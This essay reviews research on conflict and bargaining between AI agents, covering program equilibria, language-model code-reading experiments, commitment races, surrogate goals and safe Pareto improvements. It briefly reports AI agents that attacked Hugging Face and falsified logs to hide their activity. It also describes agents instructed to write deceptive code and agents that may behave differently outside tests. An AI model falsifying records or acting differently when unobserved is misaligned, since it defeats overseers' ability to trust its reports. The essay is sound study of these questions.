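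Little is publicly known about how the channel would operate. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

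A government that receives a message over the channel must still decide whether to believe it. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would say it was an accident whether or not it had ordered the attack. Technical records could support the claim, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so China would want records that the agents could not have altered. Those records might reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it had exploited. The two governments would again face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proof and secrecy, with much less time to resolve it.

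## Agents that can read each other's code

Records can sometimes confirm a message sent over a hotline, because it usually concerns something that has already happened, but they can't confirm a promise or threat about the future. People have long made promises and threats believable by visibly limiting their own options. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this works in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain by having fewer choices. In the first example of A and B, both sides preferred any share for A between 45 and 70 to a war. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 68, and B knows this, B does best to give A 68 and keep 32, because a war would leave B with 30.

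### Burned bridges, pledges and delegates

A general who burns the bridge behind his own army shows the enemy that his troops can't retreat. This is hard to fake, but he can't restore the bridge if he has misjudged the enemy. Irreversible commitments like this also suit threats better than promises. In the rearmament example, B needed to know that A would not attack next year, but a state can seldom take an irreversible step that makes it unable to attack.

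A public pledge is more flexible. A union leader who promises her members a pay rise of at least 8 per cent may lose her job if she settles for 5. But the employer can only guess how angry the members would be, and the leader may find a way to present 5 per cent as a victory. The employer may also have promised shareholders that it will offer no more than 5 per cent. If both keep their pledges, the workers will strike, though neither side wanted that.

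A negotiator can instead send a delegate who has fixed orders and no authority to depart from them. But the other side knows that the delegate can usually telephone the person who gave the orders to ask for new ones. An AI agent is already a delegate with written orders, and its principal can change them by editing a sentence.

None of these devices solves the prisoner's dilemma. A player who binds itself to cooperate unconditionally gets 0, because the other player defects and gets 3. The first player needs to bind itself to cooperate only if the other has done the same. But if two people each sign a paper that reads "I will if you will", it is unclear what they have agreed to, because they would keep their word whether both cooperated or neither did.

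### A program that cooperates only with its copies

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's text, then cooperates or defects. The program both commits its player to a strategy and carries it out, so neither player has to worry that the other will change their mind. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

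Tennenholtz's program compares the two players' program texts. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get 2 each. If one switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the opponent defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a game played only once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to two earlier writers, Howard and McAfee.

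CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the other defect. Two companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and an update by either would end the cooperation. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into hostile cliques. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating with a program that always defects.

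### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate back.

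The outcome when two FairBots meet is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which sounds like the two papers that read "I will if you will".

Two FairBots cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Suppose a system of proof can establish that *if* a certain statement has a proof, *then* the statement is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". It is clear from the code that a proof of this statement would make it true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. The statement therefore has a proof, which both programs find if they search long enough.

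The proof of this surprising result is short. Let C stand for "both cooperate", and let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then C". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof of C, and the code guarantees that C is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, C is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. L therefore has a proof, and C follows.

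The outcome depends on what the program looks for. Suppose a program cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. By the same theorem, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the program cooperates and gets nothing against a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, because that FairBot defects.

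Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different rules of proof. Barasz and colleagues consider it a weakness that FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely exploit that program. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits the unconditional cooperator.

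Duclaux and colleagues have now written this theory out as about 159,000 lines of formal proof, mostly with the help of Claude models, and checked it with software. They then simulated selection among eight programs that can read each other's code, and every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. But they worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, because running the programs' searches would take impractically long.

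### Cooperation by simulation

A simpler idea is for one program to run the other and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses chance to break the loop. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain averages 20 programs. The last one cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

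A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 in the 5 per cent of cases where the other player's program cooperates outright, and 1 in the rest. The average is 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. Lowering the 5 per cent reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain longer. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The two players don't have to choose the same probability of cooperating outright, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

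The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| Program | An exact copy | The same program, written differently | One that always cooperates | One that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

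### Language models as readers of code

Programs in real contests have done much worse than this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three ignored their opponent's code and played at random. Language models can also read an opponent's code, and they can judge what it will probably do without running it or proving what it will do.

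In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Telling Mistral Small, a weaker model, to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent.

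An error rate of one in eight is high for a model that has to decide whom to trust, especially since nobody had written these strategies to mislead it. The models were also less accurate on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's does. These models are old, though, and newer ones may well read code better.

In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. One group was told only to maximise its score, another to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to deceive where that would help, including through misleading code. Each pair met ten times. Before each meeting, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

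In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only the agents told to deceive wrote feints (code meant mainly to mislead) with any frequency. These deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The cooperative agents wrote a lot of defensive code, which helped keep their losses to the other two groups moderate.

Cooperative agents did not always prevail in the long run when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can pick up coins at each other's expense, the purely self-interested agents replaced all the others.

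Reading code may account for little of the cooperation in these games. Each prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds, so tit for tat could have produced much of it, and the agents mostly ended up with simple programs of that kind. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. Repetition alone greatly raised cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, where no player could see another's code.

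Glass had players submit their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. One player read the other's strategy, then decided whether to split 60 units of money equally or keep it all, and they later swapped roles. The first units counted for more points than later ones, so sharing lowered the giver's score by about 0.7 points and raised the receiver's by about 3.4. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of strategies and decided what a player following the first one would do.

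Of nine strategies, "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models matched at least 78 of Claude's 81 decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model is the judge.

Like "I will if you will", the winning strategy doesn't settle what happens when it meets a copy of itself. Its text was consistent with both players sharing or both taking, and Claude, the judge, chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that this choice came from a tendency of the judge, not a property of the strategy. The judge also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could publish a friendly text and then do something else.

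### Readable weights are not readable intentions

A short program can serve as a promise because its text determines what it will do and a reader can follow that text. Having all of a trained model's weights doesn't give a reader the same assurance about what the model will do.

Duclaux and colleagues ran their eight programs again while limiting what each could learn about its opponent. Cooperation generally rose with the amount that the programs could learn, except in narrow ranges where they learned little. They also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices of program) are the same as in the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

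A partner that knows an agent only through tests is in nearly this position, since the agent may behave differently outside the tests. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, because it relies on the opponent being unable to tell a simulation from the real game.

A cryptographic fingerprint would at least reveal that a principal had swapped the model. It would also make CliqueBot one of the easiest programs to imitate with trained models, although it is the most fragile, because two agents could check that they run the same model on the same instructions without either understanding how it works. But agents with different principals rarely have the same instructions, and a model can behave differently in different roles. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently as a customer than as a caterer.

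A more promising approach is for the model to write a short program and let the program make the move. The other side can then read the program and ignore the model. This works only if the program controls the move. The version of Clifton's agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot can read the other's program, but has no guarantee that the program controls which button the other presses. A marketplace that carries out every trade itself can give that guarantee. Two armies can't easily do so, since each would have to prove that no officer or other system could give the order.

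### Two demands for 60 per cent

If AI systems become able to bind themselves completely, they could make threats as firmly as promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a prize. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both lock in the demand before they find out. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

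This can happen even if both systems choose sensibly. Suppose the prize is worth 100. If neither system had committed to anything in advance, they would split it evenly. A clash leaves each with 20.

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 60 |
| A locks in 60 | A 60, B 40 | A 20, B 20 |

Locking in gains A 10 if B waits and loses it 20 if B has also locked in, so it is worth the risk whenever A thinks the chance that B has locked in is below one in three. If each locks in one time in three, they clash one time in nine, and each averages about 46.7, less than the 50 they could have had. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

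Each system could make its commitment revocable as a safeguard, but the other could exploit this. Suppose A demands 60 unless it finds that B has made an incompatible demand. If B learns of this clause, it can safely lock in a demand for 60 itself, knowing that A will give way and end up with 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each system might foresee this and keep its commitment unconditional.

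The worry about commitment races applies this reasoning to when each side commits. If one side is seen to bind itself first, the other must either give way or accept a clash. Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself early, even though the earlier it does so, the less it knows about what the other wants or has already done. It may even prefer not to learn that the other has committed first, because it would then have to give way. In the worst case, AI systems would fix their demands soon after they became able to, before they had thought carefully about bargaining.

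One reply is that a commitment influences the other side only if the other side sees it in time, so committing a millisecond earlier gains little. Tennenholtz's set-up removes the race to commit first, because both players submit their programs before either is read. But this works only for parties that have not already committed themselves. A principal can decide beforehand that its agent will submit only a demand for 60.

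A party can also adopt a policy that makes early demands unprofitable. Suppose A refuses a demand for 60 a quarter of the time. B then averages 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 by locking in, which is no more than it gets by waiting. If A refuses slightly more often, B does better by waiting. People who turn down insulting offers in the ultimatum game may discourage such offers in a similar way. But A's policy deters B only if B knows about it before locking in, so adopting the policy early has some advantage. A race to adopt this policy is less dangerous than a race to make demands, because two parties that both have the policy split the prize evenly. They can still clash if each thinks its fair share is 55.

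The Effective Altruism Foundation's version of the agenda suggests "careful commitments", in which a party threatens to fight only if the other refuses a particular split. In the example, any split that gives each side more than 46.7 is better for both than playing Chicken. If both use the same method to choose the split, they won't fight. The agenda calls this brittle, because the parties may use different methods or disagree about the payoffs. It suggests committing instead to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns making offers.

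Another reply is that an agent could follow updateless decision theory, which means always acting in the way it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to. Such an agent would not need to hurry to commit itself, because it could later act as if it had been bound all along. The Center on Long-Term Risk sets this debate aside and counts the decision to follow such a rule as a commitment in itself. The other side would still have to verify that the agent followed the rule, which is hard with a trained model.

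The strike in the earlier example came about in the same way as the two demands for 60 per cent, so this cause of conflict is not peculiar to software. But people can back out of their commitments. A union leader can decide after three weeks that the employer's pension offer justifies ending the strike. People break commitments often enough to make their promises unreliable, but this also lets them abandon threats that nobody wants to see carried out. With a perfect commitment device, they could not back out unless its designers had built in a way to do so.

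### Laws that wait for other laws

Researchers devised the theory of program games partly with human institutions in mind, and Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions among the possible "programs". Some legislatures pass laws that depend on other legislatures' laws. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states agree to give their electoral votes to whichever presidential candidate wins the most votes nationwide. A state that did this alone would give up its own say and get nothing in return, so each state's law takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes, 270 of 538, have passed the agreement "in substantially the same form".

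These laws are similar to CliqueBot, except that a court can decide that two laws are equivalent even if their punctuation differs. The laws also avoid the puzzle of "I will if you will", because the condition concerns what other states have enacted, which anyone can look up, rather than what they will eventually do.

Treaties use similar triggers. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A threshold like this means the first countries to sign don't have to act alone, but a country can still benefit without joining. Requiring every country to join prevents this, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests dates from 1996 and still hasn't taken effect, because it requires ratification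 by 44 named states and some of them haven't ratified it.

These laws are much weaker than programs in one respect, because they work only if officials obey them and the legislature doesn't repeal them. The interstate compact lets a state leave at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has qualified for office. A state therefore can't wait to see who is winning and then withdraw.

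## Surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less costly

Two AI systems that have each locked in a demand for 60 per cent can no longer avoid a clash, but they could have arranged beforehand, without changing their demands, for it to do less damage. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way of doing this in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named the idea "surrogate goals". Unlike mediation and contracts, which began with people, surrogate goals began as an idea for artificial agents, so the question here is whether people can use them too.

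### Redirecting a threat

Suppose a rival threatens to run advertisements attacking a shop unless the shop gives up customers worth 50. The advertisements would cost the shop 100 and the rival 10. The shop's AI agent gives in 90 per cent of the time, and the rival carries out its threat the other 10 per cent. On average, each threat costs the shop 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 and earns the rival 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44.

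The shop's owner now gives the agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that threats can target instead of what the owner values. The agent is to treat the rival burning 9 units of its own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 90 per cent of the time, but when it refuses, the owner loses nothing.

| | Shop's average loss | Rival's average gain |
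|---|---|---|
| Threat to run advertisements | 55 | 44 |
| Threat to burn money | 45 | 44.1 |

The shop saves 10 per threat and the rival saves 0.1, so the rival has a small reason to switch. If burning money cost the rival 10 as well, it would be indifferent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent could then give in to the original threat slightly less often.

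The agent has to give way to the new threat about as often as it did to the old one. If it gave way less than 89.8 per cent of the time, the rival would do better to go back to advertisements. The owner is tempted to make the agent give way less often, because the owner now loses 50 when it gives way and nothing when it refuses. The rival therefore needs good evidence that the agent really cares about the money.

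For the surrogate goal to help the shop, the rival also has to keep its demands about as large and its threats about as frequent as before. If it threatened the shop 23 per cent more often, or if it demanded 62 and the agent still gave way nine times in ten, the shop would be worse off than without the surrogate goal.

Demands are likely to rise slightly, since the rival's position is stronger when it would lose less by carrying out its threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the rise using the Nash bargaining solution, which sets the concession to a fully credible threat at half the difference between the harm to the target and the loss to the rival. Reducing the rival's loss from 10 to 9 therefore raises the concession by half a point, which is small compared with avoiding an average loss of 10. The concession rises more if the surrogate threat suits the rival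 much better than the original one did. The owner may not know how much better, because the rival may have private information about what it would lose by carrying out each threat, as *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how parties bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, define it for players who leave a game to representatives, such as officials or AI agents. Let Γ be the original game. Let Γˢ be a version in which the representatives have fewer actions to choose from and may have different payoffs to pursue. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach in Γ, and u gives the original players' real payoffs. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty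 and for every player,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

The players don't need to know how their representatives will play, or to agree on the odds.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. (The first number in each cell is the payoff of the country choosing the row.)

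| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country always does better with an army, so both representatives send one, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to send no army, and to treat the outcome in which both demand the desert unarmed as worth −3 to each side, though it is really worth 1. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise, its representative sends the army.

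The representatives now face the same choice as before, with the options renamed. If both would have demanded the desert before, both still demand it, but the countries get 1 each instead of −3. All the other payoffs stay the same, so the countries would benefit whatever the chance of war was. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for example, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. The old instructions therefore lead to war one time in 16, and the new ones raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

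Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt. In the unarmed game, a country actually gets more by demanding the desert whatever the other does, so a patriotic representative who realised this would always demand it. The representatives have to act on the false payoff of −3 instead, as an official might if her pay depended on it, or an AI agent might if its developer had given it that goal.

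Some games have no SPI of this kind. In the earlier game where two systems could each lock in a demand for 60, neither action is always worse than the other, so the players have no unused options to switch to, like the unarmed ones. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that payments between the players can create an SPI in some games like this. Payments don't help in the demand game, because its three peaceful outcomes already divide the whole 100.

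An outsider's money could help, though. The two systems would each write down "wait" or "lock in", then divide the prize peacefully according to what they had written. If both had written "lock in", each would keep 20, as in a real clash, and the other 60 would go to an outsider who had bought the right to it beforehand. If the buyer expects a clash one time in nine, that right is worth about 6.7, or 3.3 to each system. The sale raises each system's average from 46.7 to 50, as if they never clashed. Apart from the fixed sum from the sale, their choices have the same consequences as before. The buyer must have no influence over the play, and the systems must not learn the price until afterwards, because knowing it might change what they expect of each other.

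### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs SPIs for players who submit programs that can read each other. The construction uses renegotiation programs, each of which contains its player's original strategy as a default. When two renegotiation programs meet, each works out what the two defaults would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its default.

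For example, suppose two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to principal A and 1 to principal B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants can't agree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. By default, each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, so they don't agree. If both assistants propose the third slot when this happens, each principal gets 1, and neither assistant has had to lower its original demand.

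This seems to require the programs to propose the same improvement. In a more elaborate version, each program lists several outcomes it would accept, and its list can depend on the other program's list. If the lists overlap, a rule known in advance picks an outcome on both.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example, that worst payoff is 1, the same as from giving in completely. A player can safely offer to fall back this far because the other side would get no more from the offer than by giving in, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness.

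The guarantee is weak in some disputes. If A and B can divide a territory worth 100 in any way they like, giving everything to B is efficient, so A's guarantee is zero, less than the 45 A would get from a war. The programs might still find a better outcome, but the theorem doesn't ensure it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players sometimes have no incentive to go beyond the guaranteed payoffs.

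The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly. It also assumes that a player will include a fallback offer if it expects to do equally well with or without one. Finally, each player must be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate or for adding fallback offers. This last condition may fail, because an opponent that can count on a fallback has less to lose by holding out for more. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks making the offer conditional would probably solve this problem, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

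### Would demands stay the same?

A party that expects conflict to do little harm may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may be less careful with candles. Even if an SPI doesn't directly change anyone's demands, a party that knows the SPI is coming can choose higher demands from the start. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

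The agenda proposes two ways to make this condition precise. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. Under "foreknowledge independence", the agent's demands also don't depend on whether it *expects* the counterpart to take part. It is still an open question which of these a counterpart would insist on. The second could be much harder to satisfy, because a developer might make years of decisions about its systems knowing that a surrogate goal would eventually protect it.

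It may help if the shop's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain, because it then has something to lose from the rival's threats when it makes that decision. If the owner sets the agent's demands first, knowing that any harm will fall on the surrogate, the owner can make those demands reckless.

Oesterheld himself raised the related objection that showing an SPI is better than one default doesn't show that a party would choose it over every other strategy. In the desert game, the unarmed version is better for both countries than leaving the armed game to their representatives, but a country could instead order its representative to demand the desert every time. Renegotiation programs are meant to address this objection, since they can improve on any pair of defaults, but they do so only under the conditions about punishment described above.

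### Agreeing on an improvement

Parties may also disagree about which SPI to use. For example, A and B could draw lots for their territory instead of fighting. Both would do better on average than in a war under any lottery that gave A between a 45 and a 70 per cent chance of winning. A would argue for 69 per cent and B for 46, so they would be bargaining over the same range as before.

The fallback offers of DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem, because they secure a minimum even if the parties can't agree on anything better. A party could also accept whichever SPI the other side wanted, since by definition it would be no worse off than under its original strategy. Accepting a poor SPI makes sense when the alternative is a devastating war, but a party known to accept any SPI will probably get the smallest share of the gains.

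More powerful devices can make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) substantially more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, because payments let one side take gains from the other.

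### Losing the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that very advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without being told to. It worries that these systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule out the option first. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI system to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could prevent this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach anyone who could approve them.

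Committing early, as in a commitment race, can also remove the option of using surrogate goals, particularly if they work only when adopted before all other bargaining commitments. But delaying every commitment isn't safe either, because some commitments make an SPI possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that interventions against early commitment could do harm by preventing those commitments, and plans to test models for narrow mistakes instead of trying to change how they bargain in general.

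Its researchers report that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though the models do help with some conceptual tasks. Their evidence is anecdotal, and tests that would give scores are still in development. Reasoning well about SPIs is also a different skill from acting on a surrogate goal someone else designed.

### Language models with a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested that second skill. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, in which someone threatens the person the model is advising or acting for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens instead to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted a model with the surrogate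 goal to give in to the second threat as often as it had originally given in to the first.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. A third split the task into three separate requests. The model first decided whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. A variant of this method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

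Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations, nobody had made a threat, but the model could still stop money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these situations by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 per cent when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when it didn't.

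These were old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. Newer models may need less help, but the experiment at least shows that a developer can give a model roughly the right responses without changing much else.

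The test covered only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat or ask for more, and the shop example depends on all three decisions. A threatener could inspect the code that runs the three steps more easily than a fine-tuned network, but it would still need proof that the agent was using that code and had no instructions overriding it.

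### Duels, gas and strikes

People have often tried to make their conflicts less destructive, but few of their methods fit the definition of an SPI. Single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, seems close but can leave one side worse off. Suppose A would win a battle 60 per cent of the time but a duel only 40 per cent. The duel gives A an average of 40, less than the 45 it expects from war. Even if the odds match, the side that loses the duel might have won the battle, so the improvement holds only on average. The loser also still has an army and may still fight. Herodotus describes how Sparta and Argos agreed to settle a border dispute with 300 champions on each side. Two Argives and one Spartan survived, both cities claimed victory, and the full armies fought after all.

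Limits on weapons fail for a less obvious reason, which is that making war less harmful also changes what each side will accept. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas in war, which makes wars less terrible if both sides obey. In the private-information example, suppose an agreement halves all the losses from fighting, to 7.5 for A and either 5 or 15 for B. The soft B now has less to lose from war, so it accepts a demand of at most 75 instead of 90. A demands 75 and still has a one in four chance of war, but its average payoff falls from 78.75 to about 69.4. A would reject the agreement because it loses more from its weaker bargaining position than it gains from less harmful wars. A surrogate goal avoids this problem by keeping B's agent as motivated to avoid conflict as before.

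Surrogate goals are hard for people to adopt. A shopkeeper can't decide to care as much about a rival's burnt banknotes as about the ruin of her own business. Nobody would believe her if she claimed to. She could hire a negotiator and write the false payoffs into his contract, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, but the rival would suspect a second, private contract.

People could more easily use methods with real payoffs, like the game on paper with an outside buyer. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that depend only on promises that the other side can check by observing the game. A court can enforce such promises between companies, but not between armies.

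The closest human example may be the virtual strike. In 1999, staff at the Italian airline Meridiana worked as usual without pay, while the airline gave its revenue from the flights to charity. Both sides still lost money by failing to agree, but passengers could travel. To count as an SPI, a virtual strike must leave neither side worse off than a real one would. An airline that gives away its fares while still paying for fuel could easily lose more than it would in a real strike, so the two sides would need to agree, before or during the pay dispute, on how much it should give up. A union may also not want a virtual strike if it thinks disrupting passengers' travel is its best way to put pressure on the airline.

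## The general arguments for and against the overlap

Tests of particular methods have given mixed results. For example, contracts and delegated mediators greatly helped language models cooperate, while reputation helped them little. Researchers also argue about the overlap in general terms, asking what people and software have in common. These arguments matter most for methods that nobody has tried on AI agents yet.

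### A theory with no people in it

Both of the 2020 research agendas rely on at least the first two steps of this argument:

1. Rational parties miss deals that would benefit them all because of private information or commitment problems.
2. These problems can arise between any parties with payoffs, beliefs and choices, and AI agents have all three.
3. A device that removes the problem prevents the conflict, whoever the parties are.
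4. Devices that prevent conflict between people should therefore also prevent it between AI agents.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that AI agents can often use the same remedies for hidden information as people do. One of their examples is the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof made famous.

Suppose a good car is worth £5,000 to its owner and £6,000 to a buyer, while a bad car is worth £1,000 to its owner and £2,000 to a buyer. Half the cars are good, but only the owners know which. Buyers will therefore pay at most £4,000, the average value to them, so the owners of good cars don't sell. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, they pay at most £2,000. Each unsold good car means a lost gain of £1,000. An inspector who charges £100 to identify the good cars can make these sales possible, and is just as useful when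 software does the buying and selling.

Hammond and colleagues add that more capable AI may not solve such problems by default, because the problems come from incentives, not a lack of ability. For example, a more capable agent selling a bad car still gains by describing it as good.

The third step is the weak one. The theory specifies what a device has to achieve, such as making a promise believable, but not which device will achieve it with a particular party. The inspector doesn't help if the buyer's agent can't tell her report from a forgery. Some models are also less rational than the theory assumes. GPT-4o, for example, failed to make good use of delegated mediators. The argument is a good reason to expect conflict among AI agents to have the same causes, but a weaker reason to expect the same remedies to work, and it doesn't indicate how much they would help.

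### Habits learned from people

Language models learn from human writing, in which people return favours, resent insults and feel bound by promises. If models pick up these habits, methods for preventing conflict that rely on them may work on software that feels nothing. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, warm prompts kept more negotiations from collapsing, which fits this argument.

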